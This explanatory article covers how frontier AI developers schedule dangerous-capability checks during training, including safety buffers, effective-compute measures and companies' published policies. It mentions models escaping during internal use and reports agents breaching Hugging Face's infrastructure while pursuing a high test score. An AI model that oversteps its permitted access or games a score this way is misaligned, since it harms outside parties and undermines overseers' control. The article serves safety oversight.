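# Capability gained between successive safety checks during frontier model training

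## What a capability check is and why the gap between checks matters

A capability check is a round of tests for whether an AI model has, or is close to having, a specified dangerous capability, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, run these checks at intervals during development. Training usually continues between checks, so the model that enters the second check is more capable than the one that passed the first. The more capability a model can gain between checks, the less warning the checks give.

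### How developers make a frontier model, and where checks can fall

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers build a model in stages. The main training run, called pre-training, exposes the model to billions or trillions of examples and produces a base model with broad knowledge. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Post-training then consists of further training on narrower data and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalizes bad ones. It uses less computing power than pre-training, but since early 2025 a growing share of the improvement in models has come from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used. Developers then connect the model to tools and to software that lets it plan and act. They may use it internally, release it to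 customers, or both, and they continue to update it.

Developers can run a check at almost any point in this sequence, because they can save a copy of the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and test the copy while training continues. This copy is called a model snapshot, or a checkpoint in machine-learning papers. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) proposed that researchers test snapshots for extreme risks at regular intervals during a training run, and that developers pause the run if the results are worrying enough.

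Developers check capabilities at different points. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the published policies of twelve developers. Microsoft's policy calls for a light first assessment during pre-training, a second when pre-training ends and a third before deployment. Google DeepMind may test when a pre-training or post-training run finishes. OpenAI's policy focuses on systems it is about to deploy, and calls for testing an earlier snapshot only if forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk while still in development.

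*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, lists several kinds of test: multiple-choice questions, practical tasks that the model attempts with software tools, written answers that a human scores, and trials that measure how much better people perform a difficult task with the model's help. Nearly all of these are indirect measures. For example, nobody can ethically test whether an amateur would succeed in building a bioweapon, so evaluators test whether the model can help that amateur pass an exam on synthesizing a pathogen. A serious check also needs elicitation, which means using prompting, tools or extra fine-tuning to bring out the model's full abilities, and that takes time. The DeepMind paper concludes that developers cannot run these evaluations constantly. The check interval is the amount of training, progress or time that a developer allows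 between two evaluations.

### Thresholds and the promises attached to them

A check needs something to compare its result with. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability, fixed in advance, at which stronger safeguards become necessary. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, compares capability thresholds with two alternatives. A compute threshold, which is an amount of computation used in training, is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, since better algorithms can produce a risky model with less computation. A risk threshold, which is a probability of a given amount of harm, is the most direct, but nobody yet has the data to estimate such probabilities well. Capability thresholds fall between the two and have become the most common choice. But they are vague, and a phrase like "meaningfully increases" the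 ability to cause harm needs a lot of interpretation before anyone can write a test for it.

Developers attach an if-then commitment to a threshold. In the standard example, if a model can help novices create and deploy weapons of mass destruction, then the developer will tighten security, restrict access and monitor use in real time. Of the twelve policies that METR compared, nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting deployment, and eight give conditions for halting development. In 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers announced that a new model had set off an early-warning alert, or that they could not rule out that it had crossed a threshold, and they applied heavier safeguards as a precaution.

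An if-then commitment works only for capabilities that have a defined threshold. In April 2026, OpenAI classified its GPT-5.5 model as "High" in capability and introduced new deployment safeguards and a restricted-access program. That same month, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a demanding cyberattack exercise in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that this result triggered nothing under Anthropic's policy because the policy had no threshold for cyberattack capability.

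The response a developer promises if a check finds a dangerous capability can also change. Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023 and promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped that promise because, Anthropic argued, pausing alone would let less careful rivals take the lead. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, write that this makes the release of a model with unacceptable risks more likely, though they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They also report Anthropic's argument that the old rule gave it a reason not to declare that a threshold had been reached, because the consequences would have been so burdensome. Anthropic has since said that it remains free to pause when it sees fit. An early warning still gives a developer time to act, but how Anthropic uses that time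 now depends more on judgment than on prior commitment.

### Why a check just before release can come too late

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that powerful AI models can cause harm without being released, in three ways: someone may steal the weights, an employee may misuse the model inside the company, or the model may pursue unintended goals during internal use or even during training. Testing just before sale makes sense for most products because the danger arises when customers use them, but for powerful AI models it would be too late to prevent any harm that had already happened.

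Anthropic (2023) built the same distinction into its first policy. Deployment risks arise from use of a model, whether by customers or staff. Containment risks arise from merely possessing the model, because a thief could use the weights to make weapons or the model could escape during internal use. Restrictions on use must be ready before anyone uses the model, while security against theft must be ready before the dangerous model exists. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, which set out the general idea in the same month, uses bioweapons as an example. A developer should not deploy a model, even internally, if it cannot stop users from getting help with bioweapons. If it cannot protect the weights, it should secure them as well as it can and build no more models with that capability until its security improves.

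Containment risk is also harder to undo. A developer can end the danger from customers by withdrawing the model, but stopping a training run leaves the weights on disk, where a thief can still reach them. Anthropic's 2023 policy therefore treated the discovery of a model already past the threshold as an emergency that required locking down the weights at once and convening senior staff to decide whether to delete them. The policy also counted a model as dangerous if it was dangerous at any stage of training, including before post-training taught it to refuse harmful requests.

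A model can be in use for weeks before its release. Anthropic made an early version of Mythos Preview available to its own staff on February 24, 2026, six weeks before the release on April 7. Anthropic's system card, the document it publishes about a model's testing, has a section on an alignment assessment done before this internal deployment. An alignment assessment reviews how a model behaves rather than how much it can do.

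Harm has occurred inside this window. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several OpenAI models breached the infrastructure of the AI company Hugging Face during an internal test, after which OpenAI paused some training for two weeks. Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own, one of them during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Outside reviewers attributed the behavior of OpenAI's agents to the pursuit of a high score, so the episode is not an example of a model crossing a capability threshold unnoticed. It does show that a model can harm an outside party with no customer involved, and that this can happen during a test.

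### The condition for seeing a crossing in time

If some safeguards must be in place before a model reaches the capability threshold, a check that detects the crossing afterwards comes too late. To act in time, a developer sets an alert threshold, a test result somewhat below the capability threshold, and responds when a model reaches it. The distance between the two thresholds is the safety buffer. A check is clean if its result falls below the alert threshold.

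How large must the buffer be? Call the capability threshold *T* and the buffer *B*, so that the alert threshold is *T* − *B*. Let *J* be the largest possible jump, a jump being the capability that a model gains between two successive checks from all sources together. Let *E* be the largest amount by which the test can understate what the model can do. All four are in the same unit. A crossing is always seen in time only if

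**B ≥ J + E**

A clean check means the test result was below *T* − *B*. The test may have understated the model's true capability by as much as *E*, so the developer knows only that the true capability is below *T* − *B* + *E*. By the next check the model may have gained another *J*, which raises the limit to *T* − *B* + *E* + *J*. That limit is no higher than *T* exactly when *B* is at least *J* + *E*. With a smaller buffer, a model could pass one check cleanly and cross the threshold before the next.

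A hypothetical run with made-up numbers shows how a buffer can be too small. Capability is measured in doublings of effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. The capability threshold is 10 doublings above the starting point. The model gains at most 2 doublings between checks, and the test understates its capability by at most 1.5. The developer has chosen a buffer of 1 doubling, which puts the alert threshold at 9. The inequality requires a buffer of 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 doublings, which would put the alert threshold at 6.5.

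| Check (all values invented) | True capability | Test result | With a buffer of 1 (alert at 9) | With a buffer of 3.5 (alert at 6.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.5 | 5.8 | Clean | Clean |
| 2 | 8.5 | 7.6 | Clean | Alarm, 1.5 below the threshold |
| 3 | 10.3 | 8.9 | Clean | Training already stopped |
| 4 | 12.3 | 11.5 | Alarm, 2.3 above the threshold | Training already stopped |

With the small buffer, the model crosses the threshold between checks 2 and 3, but both checks are clean. The alarm comes at check 4, when the model is 2.3 doublings past the threshold, or at about five times the effective compute at which it crossed. In a real run, the developer would not have the column of true values and would have seen three clean results in a row before the alarm.

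Even a perfect test would not have made this schedule safe. Check 3 would have measured 10.3 and triggered the alarm, but the model would already have passed the capability threshold, because a buffer of 1 doubling cannot cover a jump of 2 between checks. With the larger buffer, the alarm comes at check 2, while the model is still 1.5 doublings below the threshold.

The inequality is harder to satisfy in practice than on paper because *J* and *E* are both uncertain. The jump includes gains from post-training and new tools as well as the main run. It also includes any gains made during testing if training continues. Anthropic gave this as its reason in 2023 for aiming at a buffer (a factor of 6 in effective compute) larger than its check interval (a factor of 4). On test error, Anthropic's log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026) includes an admission from October 2024 that its evaluations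 in one domain had not been designed to establish that buffer. Its techniques could not confidently predict the distance to the threshold, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. It thought the risk was minimal at the time because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale.

The inequality ensures that the alarm comes before the model crosses the threshold, but it assumes that the developer then stops training or already has the safeguards ready. A developer that plans to keep training while it builds the safeguards needs a larger buffer to cover what the model will gain in the meantime. This is why some developers, as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes, state the buffer in months.

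Anyone setting a schedule therefore has to choose or estimate the measure of progress, the check interval and the safety buffer. The measure supplies the unit for the other two, the interval limits how large a jump can grow, and the buffer has to cover that jump plus the error in the test. A developer can shorten the interval, which requires more testing, or widen the buffer, which means responding sooner, perhaps to a model that is still harmless. Google DeepMind's framework allows both. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the company as saying that it may test more often or adjust the alert threshold if the pace of progress suggests that its buffer "is no longer adequate".

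## Measuring how far a model has moved since its last check

The simplest measure of progress between two checks is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For the main training run, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, use a standard approximation:

**C ≈ 6 × N × D**

Here *C* is compute, *N* is the number of parameters (weights) and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that Beam uses 23.4 billion parameters for each token and trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. That works out at about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

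The number of parameters usually stays fixed within a single run, so compute grows in proportion to the tokens processed. A snapshot taken after 12 trillion tokens has used twice as much compute as one taken after 6 trillion, and a developer can decide before the run begins at which points to check the model. Heim and Koessler (2024) add in *Training Compute Thresholds* that outsiders, such as the company renting out the chips, can verify the total compute.

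But raw compute misses any gain from better algorithms or cleaner data.

### Effective compute and how to read it off a curve

A model's effective compute is the amount of training compute that a baseline method would have needed to reach the same performance. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, defines a K-fold increase in effective compute as a performance gain equal to what the baseline model would get from K times its training compute.

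To measure it, a developer needs a scaling curve, which relates compute to loss. Loss is a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Reflection AI fits a curve of this form:

**L = a × C^b + c**

The constant *c* is the loss that remains however much compute the developer adds. The constants *a* and *b* describe how the rest shrinks as compute grows, and *b* is negative. The procedure has four steps:

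1. Train a series of models of increasing size with the baseline method, and fit the curve to their losses.
2. Measure the loss of the new model on the same text.
3. Find the compute at which the baseline curve reaches that loss. This is the new model's effective compute.
4. Divide it by the compute the new model really used. The result is the gain in efficiency.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the baseline method's loss curve is L = C^(−0.1) + 1.5, where C is compute as a multiple of what the last checked model used. That model followed the baseline method, so its loss is 2.5. The new model uses twice the compute and an improved method, and its loss is 2.336. The baseline method would have reached only 2.433 with twice the compute, and would have needed 6 times the compute to reach 2.336. Effective compute has therefore risen 6x, with 2x from extra compute and 3x from better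 efficiency. In doublings, that is 1 + 1.58 = 2.58.

Because the curve is flat, a small error in the measured loss changes the answer considerably. In this example, an error of 0.01 in either direction would put the answer anywhere from 5.3x to 6.8x. Careful work can be more precise. Reflection AI found that a change in efficiency had to exceed 5%, or only 0.07 of a doubling, to stand out from random variation between training runs and samples.

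### What a 6x rise means for the size of a model

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024) equates a 6x increase in effective compute with a model roughly 2 to 2.5 times larger. The framework does not explain the range, but the upper figure can be derived. Training compute is roughly proportional to model size times training data, and the usual rule for using compute efficiently is to increase both by the same factor. If each grows by a factor *s*, compute grows by *s*², so a 6x increase in compute means a model √6, or about 2.45, times larger.

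The lower figure fits a case where better algorithms supply part of the gain. Doubling both the model's size and its training data takes 4x the compute, and a 1.5x gain in algorithmic efficiency brings the total to 6x effective compute.

Google warns that effective compute and model size are not directly related. Effective compute can rise several-fold between two snapshots of the same run while the model's size stays the same. Size is also ambiguous in many current designs. Beam, for example, has 501.3 billion parameters but uses fewer than 5% of them on any one token.

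### Whose performance, and what the measure leaves out

The definition does not specify which kind of "performance" it means. Heim and Koessler point out that effective compute can track risk only as well as the performance metric behind it. Loss on general text changes smoothly and is easy to measure, but it is only distantly related to any particular danger. Scores on tests of dangerous skills are more relevant to risk, but they are harder to measure and more likely to jump suddenly.

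As a compromise, Anthropic planned in version 2.2 to track effective compute during pre-training on a weighted set of datasets, such as coding and science, that are relevant to its capability thresholds. It called this an open research question and said it might switch to another metric.

The weights strongly affect the result. Suppose a developer gives coding and biology equal weight and averages the gains in doublings. Since the last check, the model has gained 1 doubling on coding and 3 on biology. The average gain is 2 doublings, or 4x, but the biology gain is 8x. A developer with a threshold for biological weapons should look at the biology figure separately.

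Anthropic compared each model with the last one that had undergone a comprehensive assessment, rather than with its immediate predecessor. This catches gains that build up over several small steps. If three successive models were each 1.7x ahead of the one before, none would show a 4x rise over its predecessor, but the third would be 4.9x ahead of the last assessed model.

Anthropic's definition applies to pretrained models, so it leaves out most of what happens afterwards, including fine-tuning, better prompting, and the software that lets a model use tools. Anthropic set a limit of six months of accumulated improvements for these because it had no metric that could estimate their effect more precisely. A calendar limit is easy to apply, but it relies on the assumption that six months of work always brings roughly the same gain, and it would give no early signal if one new technique brought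 several years' worth of gains.

Leaving post-training out of compute totals has become harder to justify. In 2024 Heim and Koessler argued for doing so, partly because fine-tuning typically used around 1% as much compute as pre-training. Reflection AI pretrained Beam on 6,144 chips in just under four weeks, then ran reinforcement learning on about 10,500 chips of the same type for another four weeks. A schedule based only on pre-training compute would have counted no progress during the reinforcement learning.

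### How uncertain a claimed 4x can be

A developer with its own scaling curve can measure efficiency directly, but an outsider usually has to assume that algorithms improved at some published rate. Those rates are very uncertain.

Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, produced a widely used estimate of efficiency gains in language models. They gathered more than 200 language model evaluations from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a scaling law in which the same model size and amount of data yield better performance each year. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which means efficiency grew by 2.7x a year (1.8x to 6.3x).

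In a hypothetical case, a developer finishes a model 8.4 months after its last full assessment, using twice the compute. An outside reviewer assumes that efficiency also doubled in that time and concludes that effective compute rose 4x. The table repeats the calculation with other rates of efficiency growth, including two revised figures from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

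| Assumed growth in efficiency | Per year | Over 8.4 months | Rise in effective compute (with an invented 2x in compute) | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, slow end | 1.8x | 1.5x | 3.0x | 1.6 |
| Ho and colleagues, central | 2.7x | 2.0x | 4.0x | 2.0 |
| Ho and colleagues, fast end | 6.3x | 3.6x | 7.3x | 2.9 |
| Epoch AI, author's best guess | 10x | 5.0x | 10x | 3.3 |
| Ho and colleagues with updated data, fast end | 64x | 18x | 37x | 5.2 |

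On the original interval, the claimed 4x could be anywhere from 3x to about 7x. A safety buffer that allowed for 2 doublings could then be almost one doubling too small, even before accounting for test error.

The lower rows are even less certain. Epoch AI's best guess, which also includes post-training, is 10x a year, with an 80% range of 2x to 50x. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reaches a higher figure by tracking the least compute any model has needed to match a given capability level.

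Poor data explains much of the spread. Developers often do not disclose their training compute, and benchmarks become too easy within a few years. The statistical models also make doubtful assumptions. Ho's model, for example, treated every laboratory as equally good at any given date. Parker Whitfill, a critic whom Epoch AI cites, argues that correcting this could make the growth rate as much as 9 times slower. Ho and colleagues also write that their method cannot give reliable information about short periods. This matters for setting check intervals, because the true gain in any particular eight months may fall outside even the wide range for the long-run average.

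This uncertainty applies to the share of the gain that someone attributes to better algorithms without having measured it, not to a 4x rise that comes purely from running the same method with four times the compute.

### Efficiency gains that depend on scale

Developers can avoid most of this problem by measuring the gain in-house. But they try out improvements on small models, and a method that is 3x as efficient at small scale may not be 3x as efficient in the final run.

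Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by comparing the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with the older LSTM network. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at reaching an easy loss target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one, which takes more compute. By their extrapolation, two scale-dependent changes, the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and data, account for 88% of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. By contrast, refinements to the transformer since 2017 helped about equally at every size they tried.

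The largest models tested had fewer than 30 million parameters, so Epoch AI is wary of the figures for frontier scale, which rest on a long extrapolation. Other work supports the basic effect. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) finds that some newer changes to architecture also make loss fall faster as compute grows. A University of Chicago team, writing in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, found that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate.

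A small change in slope can matter. The invented curve from earlier had an exponent of −0.1. If a new method has an exponent of −0.11, its advantage over the baseline doubles with every 1,000-fold increase in compute. A developer that measured a 3x gain on a test model would therefore get a 6x gain on a model trained with 1,000 times the compute. If the developer had also doubled its compute since the last check, effective compute would have risen 12x instead of the expected 6x.

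Estimates can also be too high. When Gundlach and colleagues combined several improvements, the total gain was 7.9x, but multiplying the separate gains had predicted 21.7x. A developer should therefore test the whole new method together at several model sizes and look at the trend. Reflection AI does roughly this, testing each change on a series of models with about 0.3 to 6 billion active parameters. It found little useful signal below 0.5 billion. The full-size model then performed as the trend across the smaller models had predicted.

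Reflection AI also adopts a new baseline from time to time. This is sensible for research but risky for a check schedule, because an improvement no longer counts as a gain once it becomes part of the baseline. The effect can be large. Gundlach and colleagues show that the same series of models improves by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs but not at all when measured against standard transformers. For safety purposes, the baseline should stay fixed at the last fully checked model until the next full check.

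### General capability indices

Another approach measures capability from test results instead of compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models on a single scale even if they took different tests. The method gives each model a capability score and each benchmark a difficulty on that scale. A model's expected score on a benchmark rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability increases, reaching 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The 2025 version used 1,324 results from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports that the published index fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

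An index of this kind captures post-training gains if the developer tests the post-trained model, but it is coarse for the distances that matter here. Using the unscaled version of the index, Ho, Denain and colleagues estimate how capability rises with compute in three families of Meta's LLaMA models. Their average implies that a 4x rise in effective compute adds about 0.23 units, with values from 0.17 to 0.28 depending on the family. A jump large enough to require a new check under Anthropic's 4x rule would therefore be about as big as the gap between the best and tenth-best models at the time, which was about 0.2 units. In November 2026 Epoch AI changed the statistical method to better estimate the uncertainty in each score.

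A general index can also miss a change in a single skill. The benchmarks cover coding, mathematics, knowledge, writing and tasks that require tools, so a model could improve sharply at virology with little effect on its overall score. Leading models already differ in their strengths. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra topped the index in September 2026 with a score of 166 but did not lead on software engineering.

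### Time horizons

METR's time horizon measures the length of task a model can complete at a set success rate, such as 50%, where length is the time the task typically takes a human. It is easier to interpret than an index score because most people have some idea of the difference between an hour's work and a week's.

Time horizons and index scores largely agree: Ho, Denain and colleagues found that their capability score explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Their two estimates together imply that a 4x rise in effective compute would multiply the horizon by about 2.4, or by 1.8 to 2.8 depending on the model family used. Because 15% of the variation remains unexplained, an individual model can be far from the trend.

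The measure suits dangers that depend on long stretches of independent work. Anthropic used a similar idea in version 2.2, under which it would treat a model as below its two thresholds for automated AI research if the model could not do a wide range of software tasks lasting two to eight hours. The measure is a weaker guide to biological danger, because METR's tasks come mostly from software work and a model could give a novice the crucial piece of laboratory advice in seconds.

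### Benchmark scores compared with the last assessed snapshot

The most direct method is to give the new snapshot the same dangerous-skill tests as the last fully assessed snapshot. This measures the right skill and can include the effects of fine-tuning and tools. But percentage scores are hard to convert into distances, because a large jump looks small on a test that is nearly too easy or too hard. On the S-shaped curve described above, with a slope of 1, a one-unit gain in capability raises a score of 50% to 73%, but raises a score of 95% only to 98%.

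Small tests are also noisy. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, the 4x rise worth 0.23 units would lift a score from 50% to about 56%. With a hypothetical 200 questions, chance alone could shift the difference between two results by about 10 percentage points either way (at 95% confidence). The developer would need roughly 1,200 questions for an 80% chance of detecting the 4x rise. A steeper benchmark would need fewer, as would comparing the two results question by question.

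Both snapshots also need the same prompts, tools and computing time, since Heim and Koessler note that slight changes in wording can produce large differences in results. A poor score from a raw pre-training snapshot is weak evidence that the finished model will be safe. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) found that the best results developers obtained after post-training rose steadily with compute, but base models' scores often did not. A base model could score lower than one from another family that used less compute. A developer should therefore fine-tune a raw snapshot before testing it, or rely on effective compute until fine-tuning is possible.

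### Which measure suits which stage

| Stage of development | Most useful measure | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Planning a training run | Raw training compute | Better algorithms and data |
| During pre-training | Effective compute, from loss on text relevant to each threshold | Post-training, tools, and sudden changes in a skill |
| End of pre-training | Effective compute, plus tests on a fine-tuned snapshot | Gains from later and better post-training |
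| During post-training | Tests of the dangerous skill, compared with the last assessed snapshot, with a calendar limit as a backstop | Small jumps, if the test has few questions or is nearly too easy or too hard |
| Before internal use or release | The same tests, with a time horizon for risks from independent action | Skills that the tests do not cover |
| Comparing models from different developers | A general capability index | A jump in one dangerous skill |

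## How often checks are required, and why those intervals were chosen

Between September 2023 and May 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published a schedule for capability checks. Each company would check its models again whenever effective compute had risen by a set factor, which was 4x for Anthropic, 2x for OpenAI and 6x for Google DeepMind. By 2026 all three had dropped these numbers and relied on the calendar, on stages of development, or on their own judgment of how much a model had improved.

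### The first schedules

Anthropic was the first to commit to set intervals, in September 2023. It promised to check its models every three months and after every 4x increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. The 4x rule tracked the growth of training, while the three-month rule was meant to account for improvements in fine-tuning and tools.

Anthropic set a fixed interval between checks to limit how far a model could overshoot a capability threshold. It accepted that a model might still overshoot, because developers train models in discrete sizes and testing one partway through a run takes effort.

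OpenAI followed in December 2023 with the first version of its *Preparedness Framework*. It set the shortest interval of the three, requiring a check whenever effective compute had more than doubled and after any major algorithmic breakthrough. It set no limit in months, but OpenAI also committed to testing as often as needed to catch any significant change in capability.

In May 2024 Google wrote that it was "aiming to evaluate" its models at every 6x increase in effective compute and for every three months of fine-tuning progress. This was a weaker commitment than Anthropic's, and Google did not plan to have the framework working until early 2025. The time limit was also imprecise, because three months of fine-tuning progress could take longer than three calendar months if a team paused work on a model.

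OpenAI's rule requires a check after every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic's after every two doublings, and Google's after about every 2.6. A developer whose effective compute grew 64-fold would have to run six checks under OpenAI's rule, three under Anthropic's and two under Google's.

The intervals are not perfectly comparable, because the definition of effective compute has changed. Anthropic's 2023 definition counted improvements in fine-tuning, but its later definition left them out. A company that made this change could keep "4x" in its policy while allowing more total progress between checks.

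### Why 4x?

Neither Anthropic nor Google explained how it chose its interval. Anthropic did say it wanted the interval to be smaller than its 6x safety buffer, but 3x or 5x would have met that constraint just as well as 4x. Anthropic also did not explain why it set the buffer at 6x.

Anthropic chose a long interval even though it wrote in the same document that there was a real risk that the next generation of models would need stronger safeguards. It expected the interval to shrink as the stakes rose, and suggested a check at every 2x for more dangerous levels of capability. If it discovered that a model had already passed a threshold, it would revise the policy, perhaps by checking more often.

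The 4x figure seems to have been a reasonable first guess. Anyone choosing the same interval today would need to estimate how much capability a 4x rise can add, because Anthropic's choice alone doesn't justify it.

### How much of a training run one interval can cover

Four-fold growth can take up most of a training run. If the chips work at constant speed, compute grows in proportion to time. A model that is a quarter of the way through its run has used a quarter of its final compute, so everything that follows is a single 4x rise. In general, the last *k*-fold rise takes up this share of the run:

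**share = 1 − 1/k**

The table applies the formula to an invented 100-day run and to a 28-day run, which is close to the pre-training time of Reflection AI's Beam model.

| Interval | Last checks in a 100-day run (invented length) | Final gap in the 100-day run | Final gap in a 28-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | Days 25, 50 and 100 | 50 days | 14 days |
| 4x | Days 6, 25 and 100 | 75 days | 21 days |
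| 6x | Days 3, 17 and 100 | 83 days | 23 days |

These are worst cases, in which the run ends just as the next check falls due. The actual gap depends on which model the developer last checked. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a 100-day run will end with 10 times the effective compute of the last checked model, and that both models use the same method. The new model matches the old one's effective compute on day 10 and reaches 4x on day 40, when the developer checks it. The next check would fall due at 16x, but the run ends at 10x, so the model trains for another 60 days and its effective compute grows by another factor of 2.5 without a check. Unless a separate rule requires a check at the end of training or before release, the finished model goes untested.

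Real runs are less regular than this. If a developer doubles its number of chips halfway through the 100 days, more of the compute is used late in the run, and the worst-case gap at 4x shrinks from 75 days to about 63. Anthropic also warned that performance may not rise linearly with compute in the middle of a run, so a snapshot at a quarter of the final compute is only roughly 4x behind the finished model.

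A longer gap in days does not necessarily mean a larger jump. The 4x rise from day 25 to day 100 is 2 doublings, the same as from day 6 to day 25. But a longer gap leaves more time for theft or internal misuse, and for researchers to find better ways to fine-tune the model.

A calendar limit addresses this, but only in long runs. When checks are also required at every 4x increase in compute, Anthropic's original three-month limit could trigger a check first only in a run longer than about 120 days. With a six-month limit, the run would have to last more than about 240 days.

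If the developer instead tested the 100-day run at equal intervals of 25 days, compute would grow 2x between the first check and the second, then 1.5x, then 1.33x. The jumps would shrink as the model became more capable, which is when it is most likely to cross a capability threshold unnoticed. This schedule requires two more checks than the 4x schedule, on days 50 and 75.

### Frequent checks or thorough ones

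In October 2024, Anthropic kept the 4x interval but extended the time limit from three months to six. Anthropic said the three-month limit had forced its teams to prioritize frequent testing over more comprehensive testing and better methods.

In its review of the policy's first year, Anthropic gave the example of its latest round of checks, which finished three days late, and said the delay had let its teams improve their elicitation. Anthropic also found that some tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It did not blame the schedule for those omissions, though a team in a hurry could easily leave such steps out. A useful three-day delay is weak evidence for adding three months to the interval, but the people running the tests were in the best position to know how the deadline affected their work.

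The 2024 policy also made explicit that there were two levels of testing. Anthropic would first make a preliminary assessment of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one that had been through a comprehensive assessment. Either of these was enough:

- a rise of at least 4x in effective compute, measured on automated tests in areas relevant to risk
- six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods

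The Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, could also order a comprehensive assessment at any time. Otherwise the model needed no further testing.

A comprehensive assessment took much more work. Anthropic had to map how someone could use the model to cause harm, test for the skills involved, and try to draw out as much capability as a realistic attacker could. It also had to forecast how much the results might improve before the next round. It aimed to finish the assessment and decide what to do within about a month.

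The policy allowed for shorter intervals in two situations. If a model fell just below a threshold, the officer could limit further training to less than 4x until stronger safeguards were ready. If Anthropic had a model that needed stronger security than it could yet provide, it would monitor new models in pre-training and pause the run if one became as capable as that model, so the permitted rise in capability was effectively zero.

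Computing power is not the main cost of frequent checks. Anthropic's 2023 policy counted a model as dangerous if extra post-training worth less than 1% of its training cost could make it so. Suppose, then, that each check uses 1% of the compute that the snapshot has consumed so far. Early snapshots are cheap to test, because they have consumed little. Over a long run, the total comes to this share of the final training compute:

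**total = 1% × k / (k − 1)**

That is 2% with checks at every 2x, 1.3% at every 4x and 1.2% at every 6x. Checking at every 2x instead of every 6x would add less than 1% to the compute used.

Finding time for the checks is harder. In the hypothetical 100-day run, a 2x schedule puts checks on days 25, 50 and 100. If each takes 30 days, the check that begins on day 25 ends on day 55, five days after the next one was due. By then the model has had 2.2 times as much compute as the snapshot being tested. Even a 4x interval is too short for a month-long check in a run like Beam's, where the last 4x increase in compute takes about three weeks, so pre-training would end before the results arrived.

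The usual approach is to run cheap tests often and expensive ones only when the cheap tests' results are concerning. Anthropic proposed in 2023 that a model might take a simple multiple-choice test first, and a more thorough evaluation only if it did well. In 2025, OpenAI adopted a similar division between automated tests that it can run often and "deep dives" that examine what those tests have found.

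This works as long as most models fail the quick test. By February 2026, that was no longer true for biology. Anthropic reported that its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer use those tests to argue that the risk was low, though passing them did not show that the risk was high. The company had supported a large laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

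At that time, neither kind of check gave timely warning in biology. Running the quick tests more often would not have helped, because their results no longer distinguished safe models from dangerous ones. A shorter interval is useful only if the developer has a test that is both fast and hard enough for current models.

### What replaced the fixed multiples

Version 3 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in February 2026, has no 4x rule. Instead, the company publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, assessing its safeguards and the danger from its models. On December 2, Anthropic still listed version 3.4, from July 2026, as current.

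Under version 3.4, a Risk Report covers every model Anthropic has released to the public. It covers an internal model only if the company decides that the model could pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones, either from misaligned behavior in high-stakes settings or from automating research. Any internal model that does large-scale research with full autonomy meets this condition automatically.

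Anthropic must do an additional analysis between reports if it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analyzed in public, or if it decides that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of those two kinds. In the second case, it has 30 days to publish the analysis.

The old 4x rule applied to a model in training, whether or not anyone was using it, while the new rules apply to models in use. The new rules also set deadlines for publishing an analysis rather than for running a test. They depend on Anthropic's own decisions, because "significantly more capable" has no numerical threshold and the 30 days begin when the company reaches its conclusion, not when the model acquires the capability.

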